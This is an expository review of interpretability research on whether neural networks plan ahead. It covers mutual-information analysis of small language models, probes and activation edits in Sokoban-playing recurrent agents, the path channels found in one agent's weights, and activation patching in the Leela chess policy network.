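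### Planning horizon and alternative routes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes because a probe's score depends on the probe as well as the model. They trained a separate network to compress each large set of activations into one of a few hundred codes, without telling it what to look for. They then measured the mutual information between the codes for two parts of the computation:

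I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Mutual information is zero when knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and it rises as each code predicts the other better. The researchers compared the code for the whole prompt with the codes for the model's final-layer activations at each later token. They tested models the size of GPT-3 Small (about 125 million parameters), which they trained either in the usual way or to predict several tokens at once.

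On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information at the tenth token after the first was about a fifth of its initial value. It lasted much longer in a path-finding task, where the prompt lists the connections of a random graph in shuffled order and the model must write a route from node 1 to node 2. When the route had two intermediate nodes, the prompt's activations shared more information with the second than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal.

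They also asked whether the model represents routes it doesn't take. Each graph had two correct routes and at least one decoy, which started at node 1 but never reached node 2. Using only puzzles the model solved, they measured the mutual information between the prompt code and the unused correct route, then divided it by the mutual information between the prompt code and a decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations carry more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy.

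| Training | Nodes between start and goal | Ratio | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 2 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens | 2 | 6.29 | 88% |
| One token at a time | 4 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 4 | 1.82 | 85% |

The design of the graphs could explain both results more simply. The goal, node 2, has only two neighbours, one on each correct route. A network that merely picks out the connections containing node 2 will have information about the last step of both routes and none about the decoy, without needing to follow either route or compare them.

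More generally, the prompt's activations and the later ones can share information even if the model works out each node only when it is due, because both depend on the same graph. The researchers say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within one experiment. The compression is also severe. On the shorter routes, it reduces an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes.

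### How a probe can succeed without a plan

Correlation with the prompt is the hardest problem to avoid in ordinary text. Dong and colleagues always had the model choose its most probable token, so each prompt led to exactly one response. A good enough classifier could therefore, in principle, predict any property of the response from the prompt's text alone. The appropriate control is to train such a classifier and measure how much better the probe does. Random guessing and word frequencies are too weak as baselines because neither takes the whole prompt into account.

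The risk that a probe learns the task on its own is easier to reduce, either with control tasks or by varying the probe's size. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at or before 128 hidden units, which makes memorisation less likely. Wu and colleagues had a stronger safeguard in their artificial task, where the correlation between x and sin(10x) is less than 10⁻²⁰, so a linear probe could not have computed the sine from the input. Probe scores also need a baseline for how predictable the target is, because a probe can predict a constant target perfectly even when the activations contain no information about it.

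None of these controls rules out passive copying by attention, which Ma and Rui suspect in their rhyme experiments. Ruling it out requires an intervention, so *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which looks for upcoming story events in activations, measures decoding separately from the effects of steering.

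## Probes and interventions in the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and tested each part of their definition of planning separately. They used probes to decode the agent's plans, examined how those plans changed from tick to tick for signs that the agent evaluated them, and then edited the activations to see whether the agent's moves changed.

Their agent has three layers and three ticks per move, like FAR AI's, but they trained it for 250 million steps instead of 2 billion. It solves 97.3 per cent of levels outside its training set. The board has no outer wall, so the grid is 8 × 8. For every square, each layer keeps 32 numbers in its cell state, the memory it carries from one tick to the next.

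### Two predictions for every square

Because a push changes only a few neighbouring squares, Bush and colleagues expected a Sokoban plan to consist of information about individual squares. They looked for two kinds. The agent approach direction records whether the agent will step onto a square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. The box push direction records whether the agent will push a box off the square again before the level ends and, if so, in which direction the next box will move.

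Both have five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers worked them out after the agent had finished each level. The box values, drawn as arrows on the board, trace the routes the boxes will take.

The smallest probe sees only the 32 numbers g that one layer stores for one square. It computes

score of value k = wₖ · g

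and picks the value with the highest score. With five values it has 160 parameters, and it uses the same ones at every square, so it has little room to learn Sokoban for itself. A larger probe sees the surrounding 3 × 3 patch. The researchers trained both on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They trained baseline probes in the same way on the raw board.

Accuracy would be misleading here because the correct answer for most squares is "never". The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the probe's "up" answers are right) with recall (how many of the true "up" squares it finds):

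F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for each of the five values.

| Prediction | Probe sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
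| Box push direction | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Probes on the network's activations easily beat the one-square baseline, which uses only whether the square holds a wall, a box or a target. For agent approach direction, the baseline never correctly predicts "up", "down" or "left". The gap shows that the network has gathered information from elsewhere on the board and combined it into a form that a very simple probe can read. Widening the patch roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds much less to the network probes' score, which suggests that the network stores most of each prediction at the square it concerns.

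Good heuristics could also use the whole board, so the gap doesn't show that the network made these predictions by planning. The researchers also didn't report probing a network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes that control for a network trained on a board game. Probes failed on the random version, so their success on the trained one reflected something it had learned.

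The main result also holds for a second agent. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a later version of FAR AI's study of the DRC, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes for the same two predictions on hard levels. They report F1 scores of 86 per cent for boxes and 72 per cent for the agent, but they calculate F1 differently, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. In later work on the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues read much of this information without a probe, from single grids of activations called path channels.

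### What the choice of concepts could hide

Bush and colleagues chose the two concepts in advance. They also assumed that the agent stores each prediction at the matching square, in a form that a linear probe can read. These assumptions could have been wrong, so the high scores confirmed what the researchers had predicted, as well as describing the agent. Their conference slides also present the concepts and the square-by-square layout as hypotheses.

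Alternative probes that predicted only whether the agent or a box would use a square, without the direction, scored only slightly better, so the network seems to represent directions. Probes for the opposite end of each move (the direction in which the agent leaves a square, or from which a box arrives) scored somewhat lower.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of timed actions, such as left on the next move and up on the one after. They trained linear probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead from a layer's entire cell state. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes but did only a little better than the baseline. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't plan in this way, although a linear probe would miss a list stored in a more complicated form.

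The researchers define a plan as a sequence of actions, but the arrows they decode show routes, not which box the agent will push first. Each square also has only one arrow per concept, for the next visit or the next push. If the network held two rival routes through the same square, or a score for each route, these probes would not reveal it. This choice of concepts therefore makes a single plan easier to find than a comparison between several.

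### How a plan grows

The decoded plan changes most clearly in one set of handmade levels. The agent starts beside a box, which is beside a target at the mouth of a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but permanently blocks the corridor.

In one of these levels, the corridor is 14 squares long and the first box is directly above the agent. The researchers made the agent wait for five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, and decoded its intended path after every third tick. After three ticks, the path led up into the box, and pushing it that way would have blocked the corridor. Over the following ticks, a second stretch of path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor towards its mouth. When this stretch reached the target at the mouth, where the agent would have to walk, the start of the plan changed to pushing the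 first box right, out of the way. The agent solves this level with five thinking steps but fails it without any.

If the path grows at a steady rate, longer corridors should need more time. For each of four corridor lengths, Bush and colleagues tested the agent on 80 levels and counted the thinking steps it needed to solve at least half. It needed none for 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14. Each extra thinking step, or three ticks, was enough for about four more squares. Information of any kind takes time to cross the board, so these counts alone could also reflect a delay in detecting the far box. That explanation is less likely because the decoded path itself was spreading along the corridor.

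Routes for boxes develop in a similar way. In another level, the decoded plan sent two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks, although one of them could not reach any other target. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the other box's route switched to a free target. In another case, the plan first routed a box through a corridor where the agent could not have got behind it to push, then switched to a longer but workable route. Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans.

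The researchers designed these levels as illustrations, to make the plans easy to see. In ordinary play, they also gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and compared the plan decoded at each tick with what the agent went on to do. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, as expected if extra time improves the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues used the same method to test whether the FAR AI agent has an unusually poor plan when it starts walking in a circle, and whether the plan improves as it walks. On hard levels, the box plan's F1 was 51 per cent at the start of a circle, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in levels where the agent was not circling. F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and 0.60 outside them. Both predictions held on average, although the two distributions overlap.

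### The comparison with bidirectional search

Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel form of bidirectional search. An ordinary forward search starts from the present position and follows possible moves until it reaches the goal. A bidirectional search also works backwards from the goal and stops when the two halves meet, which can save a great deal of work. With b options at each step and a solution d steps long, a forward search may have to consider

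bᵈ sequences, against 2 × b^(d/2) for a search from both ends.

In the agent, some decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, and in some levels they met. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of routes to consider. With three options at each step, a ten-step search from one end covers 59,049 routes, while two five-step searches that meet in the middle cover 486. Several of the agent's routes also grew during the same tick. A standard search program extends one position at a time, but the DRC applies the same computation to every square at once, so it can extend many routes together.

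The comparison fits how the routes grow better than how the agent chooses between them. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists four claims about how such an agent forms plans: it refines them gradually, revises bad ones, works from both boxes and targets, and extends several partial plans in parallel. Bush and colleagues measured gradual refinement over many episodes. For the other three claims, they rely mainly on plans decoded from selected levels and do not count how often each pattern occurs.

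Search also requires comparing alternatives. The agent might drop a bad route because it compared that route with a better one, or because it detected a fault and repaired it. The researchers' experiments with changing walls fit the repair explanation slightly better. When they added a wall across the planned route, the agent found a new route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them.

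Taufeeque and colleagues looked more directly for a comparison of plans. They could decode the agent's overall estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but they found no separate values for alternative plans. They conclude, with low confidence, that their DRC does not search by comparing several plans, though they acknowledge that it might do so in a way they failed to detect.

### Forcing the agent onto a longer route

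To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues used the probes' own weights to edit the cell state. For a chosen square and value k, they changed the 32 numbers to

new g = g + wₖ

which raises the probe's score for that value.

The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short route or a long one. Rotating and reflecting these levels gave 200 of each kind. The agent normally takes the short option. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares along the short option. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long option until the agent set off along it. The intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long option.

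As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. They used five trained and five random sets of vectors and edited one layer at a time.

| Edited layer | Walking: trained | Walking: random | Pushing: trained | Pushing: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors worked far better, especially in the last layer. But random vectors also put the agent on the longer route in roughly 30 per cent of cases in most conditions, and the results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points between sets. Some random edits probably disrupt whatever the network stores along the short route, leaving the long one as the best remaining choice. For pushing, the 56 per cent success rate in the first layer is therefore much weaker evidence than the 81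 per cent in the third.

### Whether the agent uses the plan

The agent might have taken the long route without using a plan in the normal way, if the "never" vectors acted like imaginary walls that it walked around. When the researchers left out these vectors and added only the direction at the start of the long route, success fell, much more for walking than for pushing. Much of the walking result therefore depended on discouraging the short path. But after four steps of the full intervention, the plan decoded from the agent had changed to the long route, including squares that the researchers had not edited.

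A further experiment is harder to explain in this way. It used 200 levels like the one with the corridor, none of which the agent can solve without thinking steps. In one version, Bush and colleagues edited the agent's representation of only the square at the corridor's mouth, adding the vector that predicts the agent will step through it. The edit did not specify what to do with the box. In layer 2 it was highly successful, and the agent first pushed the box out of the way and then solved the level. Editing the representation of a later step had changed an earlier push, which is what internal planning requires.

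Adding a direction for the box worked no better than adding random vectors in layer 2, but in layer 3 it worked much better than the edit to the corridor's mouth. The researchers suggest that the agent detects, in or just after layer 2, conflicts between its planned path and the boxes, and that a change to the path in layer 3 comes too late to affect the push.

Handmade levels with two clear options may make the agent unusually easy to redirect. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on their own DRC, with about 24,000 cases from standard hard levels. They changed the activation h as little as possible while raising the probe's score for a chosen direction to a fixed value α:

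new h = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weights for that direction. The researchers also set the scores for the other values to zero. When they edited the box plan only at the box's current square, the box went the chosen way in 49 per cent of cases. Equivalent edits to the agent's path worked in only 7 per cent of cases.

Many of the failures with boxes involved pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent. In most cases where they had imposed a poor plan, the agent formed a better one once they stopped editing. If the edited numbers alone determined its moves, the agent would have made the harmful pushes too. It seems to combine the edited information with what it has stored about other squares. Taufeeque and colleagues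 offer another possible explanation, that an edit to one square contradicts the rest of the plan and causes the network to malfunction.

Together, the experiments make it likely that the box plan guides the agent in ordinary play. The evidence for the path plan is weaker because it comes almost entirely from handmade levels. Both teams suspect that the agent mainly works out where the boxes should go and then chooses its own movements to fit.

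### When the plans appear in training

If thinking time helps the agent by improving these plans, the plans and the benefit should develop together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels that copy solved only when given five thinking steps.

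How much copies of the agent benefited from extra thinking time was strongly correlated with how well probes could decode their plans. Copies benefited reliably only once probes could decode the plans well. The copies that benefited were also the ones whose decoded plans improved during the thinking steps, which links the benefit to planning more closely than the correlation does.

Still, many things improve together early in training, and all 50 copies come from a single run. An agent that has barely learned the game may also move erratically, which would make its future moves hard to decode whether or not it plans. The timing supports the view that the agent plans, but could not establish it without the interventions.

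### Other networks and another game

A DRC is well suited to storing a map of Sokoban because its memory is already a grid. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated parts of the study on other networks. In a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, only some of the later layers held clear plans. Probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but editing the box plan worked much better in layer 6. Layer 8 may hold a copy of a plan that has already had its effect.

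The researchers also tested a ResNet with 24 blocks, which must form any plan from scratch before each move. The box routes became easier to decode up to about the tenth block, and the agent's own path up to about the sixteenth. This is consistent with the network working out the box routes first. The researchers drew the plan block by block for four levels, and in two of them it was complete by the tenth block. However, edits succeeded most often in the first block, where the plan was harder to decode. The researchers suggest that the network forms a rough plan there and refines it later. An early edit may instead change how the network processes the board, as if a wall had been added, with the planning happening afterwards.

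The results for Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts, are more tentative. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on this game and first probed for agent approach direction, as in Sokoban, but found little sign of it. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or a ghost the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed as the game went on.

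The researchers chose the 16-step limit after the original concept had failed, so this result is exploratory, and they report no interventions to test it. They think that even the revised concept only correlates with whatever the agent uses. The Mini PacMan agent shows how much a negative result depends on the choice of concept, because the researchers would have found almost no evidence of a plan if they had stopped after their first probe. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* also reports planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents, in an open-ended foraging world.

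## The planning procedure in the Sokoban network's weights

Probes can detect a plan in the Sokoban agent's activations, but they don't show how the agent makes one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the planning procedure in the weights of FAR AI's DRC(3,3), the network that walks in circles before it starts some levels. They released a preprint in 2025 and presented a revised version at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2, which made it practical to inspect much of it by hand.

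### Path channels

In each layer, the network's hidden state consists of 32 grids called channels, with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that many of them each track movement in a single direction. They call these path channels. In a box-right channel, for instance, a high value on a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. A researcher can read this information directly from a path channel, whereas a probe has to combine dozens of numbers to recover it. The researcher must first adjust for sign and position, because some channels use negative numbers for planned moves and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board.

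| Group | Channels | What the channels represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the path channels. The short-term ones hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and the long-term ones hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Having both lets the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square, which a probe with one arrow per square cannot show. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, and then moves to a short-term channel.

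Because people had assigned the channel labels by eye, Taufeeque and colleagues checked them by trying to predict each channel's values with a linear formula. When the formula used only the present contents of a square, its predictions for the box channels had an average correlation of 0.21 with the real values. Adding the agent's later moves raised this to 0.66. The channels therefore hold more than a copy of the board, although a formula based on one square is a weak baseline.

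The researchers also erased the information that selected channels had stored from earlier moves, so the network had to recompute those channels' values from its other activations. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of medium levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To check whether the difference was due to the larger number of path channels, they erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the number solved still fell by 41.3 per cent. The path channels hold most of the plan, but the loss from erasing the others is not negligible.

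Finally, they edited the channels in 10,000 positions to make the agent choose a different move. The table includes the results of their earlier interventions with probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels (two kinds) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box plan, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent path, using a probe | 20.7% |

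The near-perfect scores for next-action channels are weak evidence of planning, because these channels come just before the output and editing them is almost the same as choosing the move. For boxes, the error margins of the channel and probe results overlap, but the channels did much better than the probe for the agent's own path. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to moments when the agent was pushing a box, because agent-movement channels have no effect then. All these figures count a success if any alternative direction works.

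### How the weights extend a path

The network's layers are connected by kernels, which are 3 × 3 grids of weights. For each square, a kernel multiplies one channel's values on that square and its eight neighbours by the nine weights, and adds the total to a channel in the next computation. If a kernel from one box-right channel to another has a large weight only for the neighbour on the left, the second channel will be active one square to the right of wherever the first is active. This adds the next push in the same direction to the plan.

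Taufeeque and colleagues call such weights plan extension kernels. Others have their large weight on the opposite side and extend a path backwards, adding the push that must come before. Turn kernels connect channels for different directions. For a box-right channel R, a simplified version of the whole update at column x is

new R(x) = a · R(x − 1) + a · R(x + 1) + b · (turns from other channels) − (obstacles and targets)

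The weight a for going straight is larger than the weight b for turning, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.

Other weights start the paths. Before the board reaches the main layers, it passes through two convolutions with no nonlinear step between them. The researchers could therefore combine these with the kernels that follow into one 9 × 9 kernel for each channel. Many of these kernels respond to a box or a target a few squares away, and they start paths leading away from boxes and paths leading towards targets.

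Here is how a plan would grow on a 5 × 5 board surrounded by walls. The agent is at A, the target is at T, and the box is on the square with the first right-pointing arrow. Each arrow marks a square that is active in a box-right or box-down channel.

```
Start           One extension     Two extensions
. . . . .       . . . . .         . . . . .
A → . . .       A → → . .         A → → → ↓
. . . . .       . . . . ↓         . . . . ↓
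. . . . ↓       . . . . ↓         . . . . ↓
. . . . T       . . . . T         . . . . T
```

At the start, the network has activated box-right on the box's square and box-down on the square above the target. The forward kernel extends the box's path to the right while the backward kernel extends the target's path upward. After two extensions, the last push to the right would move the box to a square where box-down is already active, so the two paths form a complete route of six pushes. The real network starts paths in several directions and can extend them more than once per tick, because each layer has its own path channels.

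The network then converts the box's route into moves for the agent. One set of kernels copies a box-down channel into an agent-down channel and shifts it one square up, where the agent must stand to push the box down. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the agent's path to each box. This supports both Sokoban teams' suspicion that the agent plans mainly for the boxes. After each move, the new board input cancels the planned step the agent has just completed.

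### Walls, dead ends and competing routes

With extension kernels alone, paths would run through walls and past targets. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values at the squares where a path should stop.

Negative values also let the network abandon a path it has already built. The extension kernels carry both negative and positive values along a path, so a negative value at a dead end spreads back and erases the last few steps. In a 20 × 20 level the researchers designed, a path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because going straight has the larger weight. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The negative value there spread back to the junction and weakened the upward path. The alternative route then grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the second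 wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

They repeated this intervention on transitions from 512 levels, selecting cases in which a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as choosing between routes, but they did not retest without those cases. The result is good evidence for how the network erases long-term plans, but it does not show how often the network backtracks in ordinary play.

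The 5 × 5 board above can also be solved by pushing the box down first and then along the bottom row. Both routes could begin to grow, so the network must select one at the box's square. The kernels between short-term channels for different directions are inhibitory, so each active direction weakens the others and a small advantage grows. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. They built a level with two equally good routes, and the route with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within two steps. When they set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can keep a plan for later that conflicts with its next push.

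To find out how the network chooses between routes, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left, the network completed both and kept the longer one, which had reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to favour a route that reaches the target early and with a strong activation. Such a route is usually the shortest, because routes grow one square at a time.

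### A transition model and a value function

Programs that search usually have a transition model, which predicts the position that follows from each action, and a value function, which estimates how good a position or plan is. In the preprint, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC learned counterparts of both. They call the extension kernels a transition model "in the sense that they encode the dynamics of Sokoban". A kernel that activates the next square to the right encodes that a box pushed right moves one square right. It doesn't produce a picture of the whole future board. In the abstract of the conference version, they claim only "part of a learned transition model", which fits the evidence better.

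In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their ICLR talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim "sort of a value function", though the conference abstract does not mention one. They base the comparison on the strength of the path activations. A signal that a path fails spreads along it from the dead end, and the strongest path survives, much as a search program passes values back and picks the best move. But the strength of a path is a poor estimate of future reward, because training penalised every step and the path channels do not record a route's length. This is how the 13-square route could win. The network also has a separate output that estimates future reward, and the researchers conjecture that it probably counts the active squares in the path channels.

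The preprint and the slides also describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The significance of this label depends on how strict the definition is. The research that led to the Sokoban studies began with FAR AI's work on a maze network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the note on that network, describes even it as technically a learned optimizer, but says its range of goals is too narrow for it to be useful in studying more capable optimizers.

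In 2024, after the probe experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the DRC does not search. The winner-takes-all experiment makes the question harder to settle, because the network held two routes at once and had a mechanism for deciding between them. At least on levels designed to show this, it generates alternatives and chooses among them, as search requires. But it evaluates them crudely. A path weakens if it runs into an obstacle, and otherwise the path that has grown stronger wins. There is no sign that the network predicts and compares the final results of each path.

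### Parts of the network without an explanation

Even the labelled channels are only partly understood. The kernels described above are averages over many, and the researchers note that most individual kernels differ from the ideal pattern, often because they are shifted or include an extra square or two. The researchers also can't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save walking, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can make it choose a different and sometimes worse plan.

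A complete account should let someone write a simpler program that makes the same decisions. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to write out the network's algorithm as an explicit causal graph, but they list this among the methods that did not work well. They have ablations and successful interventions, but they lack a simpler replacement for the network, and such a replacement is one of the four results that *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for.

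They did, however, use their account to repair a failure. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards and can solve some larger ones if a small probe replaces its final part, which only fits the original size. It fails on others. The researchers found the cause in the path channels, where activations faded as a path grew. If each extension kept 90 per cent of the strength, for example, only 12 per cent would remain after 20 squares. They multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, where its previous limit was 15 × 15, and a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level. A larger factor can make the plan chaotic, but the best setting is uncertain. In the preprint, a factor of 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop on a 40 × 40 level, while the main text of the conference version gives 1.4 as the factor that helped. The repair is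 still valuable evidence, because it came from an explanation of the failure and worked on boards far larger than those used in training.

### How the weights compare with the probes

Reading the weights shows how a plan grows. It also reduces the risk of mistaking a probe's computation for the network's, because a path channel can be read without a trained classifier. The network applies the same kernels to every board, so an explanation of them isn't limited to the levels in a test set. But people still had to name the channels, and a kernel that could extend a path may have little effect if other weights cancel it.

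The evidence from the weights matches the evidence from decoded plans on the main points. The weights contain mechanisms for the two-way growth and the revisions of plans that Bush and colleagues saw. The kernels' small size also helps explain why their agent needed more time for longer corridors.

The two teams found similar plans in separately trained networks, using different methods. Bush and colleagues trained their own agent, which received a symbolic board instead of an image, and they probed its cell state rather than its hidden state. In FAR AI's network, replacing the old cell state with its average reduced performance by only 21 per cent, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level.

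In other ways, the two studies were not independent. They share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and Taufeeque and colleagues knew about the two-way growth of plans before they looked for it in the kernels. Both agents have the same design and learned from the same collection of levels. A DRC updates each square mainly from its neighbours, so almost any route-finding method it learns will probably spread from square to square.

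In the conference version, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and found path channels and plan extension kernels in all of them. This makes it likely that this design usually learns this kind of procedure in Sokoban. It doesn't show whether other designs would, and the ResNet that Bush and colleagues probed, for example, may build its plans in another way.

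## Patching and ablation in the Leela chess network

Leela's policy network has 109 million parameters, more than 80 times as many as the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues inspected by hand. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela by changing or removing activations at chosen squares and measuring how much less likely it became to play the winning move. They did not try to read a planning procedure from its weights.

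### From a board to a move in one pass

In normal play, Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible continuations from the policy network's suggestions and the value network's estimates. Without this search, the policy network had to choose each move in one pass. It had learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so training rewarded it for matching those results, however the network computed them.

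The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and it stores 768 numbers for every square. In a language model, a token can take information only from earlier tokens, but here every square can take information from every other. After the last layer, small networks convert each square's numbers into two vectors, a for a piece leaving the square and b for a piece arriving there. The score of a move from square s to square t is

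score(s → t) = aₛ · bₜ

and a softmax over the legal moves gives their probabilities.

In the puzzle introduced earlier, White wins by moving a knight to g6. The score of that move depends directly on only two squares, g6 and the square the knight leaves, so the rook's later move to h4 can influence the choice only if information about it reaches one of them. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that Leela stores information about a future move on the squares the move involves, and they used this guess to choose where to intervene.

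Leela normally receives the last eight board positions as well as the present one, so changing one piece would have meant inventing a matching history. The researchers instead retrained the network briefly to work from the present board alone, and it played as well as before.

### Which puzzles the study kept

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best continuation for both sides, which had to be at least three moves long, counting each side's turn as one move. The example has exactly three:

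1. White's first move is the knight to g6, which gives check to the king on h8.
2. Black's reply is to take the knight with the pawn from h7, which opens the h-file.
3. White's follow-up, the player's second move, is the rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

To remove puzzles that simple heuristics could solve, Jenner and colleagues used Little Demon 2, a small convolutional version of Leela with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if this network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50 per cent. They also required Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles, 2.5 per cent of the original set.

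The condition on Black's reply matters because White's follow-up depends on that reply. If Black had two good replies, Leela might prepare a different follow-up for each, and the researchers would not know which to look for. With one correct line, they could name the follow-up's target square in advance and test it. But the condition also prevents the main experiments from showing whether Leela compares several lines.

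The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first move and the reply have the same target square, from 47 per cent to 83 per cent. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Nearly all the experiments had stronger effects in these puzzles than in the rest.

According to the paper, the researchers chose the filter by looking at puzzles and did not tune it to their results. In a post about the project, Jenner and colleagues recall that early experiments on a broader set of puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and that the results became cleaner as soon as they filtered with the weaker network. Jenner adds in a comment that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. The effect sizes that follow are therefore close to the largest one could expect.

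### Patching the square of a future move

For activation patching, the researchers needed a second, "corrupted" board for each puzzle, almost identical to the first but with a different best move. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the original best move below 10 per cent but lowered Little Demon 2's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. It also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often create a new and stronger move. Of the remaining candidates, it picked the one that changed Little Demon 2's output least.

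Because the chosen changes hardly affect the output of the weaker network, Little Demon 2, patching mostly tests what Leela computes beyond the simple features that both networks detect. If the change had been a new pawn attacking g6, for example, even a simple network would have detected that the knight move had become worse.

In the example, the two boards differ on h6. That square lies between h4 and Black's king and must be empty for the rook to give check, so the corrupted board must have something there. The knight sacrifice no longer leads to mate on that board. Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the corrupted board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the knight move.

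The effect of patching a square depended on the layer. In an early layer, the largest effect came from patching h6, the only square where the input had changed. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although its contents were the same on both boards. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect. One would expect this order if Leela first computes whether a rook on h4 would give mate and then uses the result to score the knight move.

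The same pattern holds on average across all puzzles. Patching the follow-up's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. The researchers compared this with the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the target square of the player's first move. Those largest effects averaged only 0.55. The comparison is strict because the follow-up's target square was chosen in advance, while the other square was picked from about 60 for having the largest effect.

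The table converts these two averages into probabilities for three starting points.

| Probability of the correct move before patching | After a drop of 0.55 | After a drop of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 80% | 70% | 38% |
| 95% | 92% | 74% |

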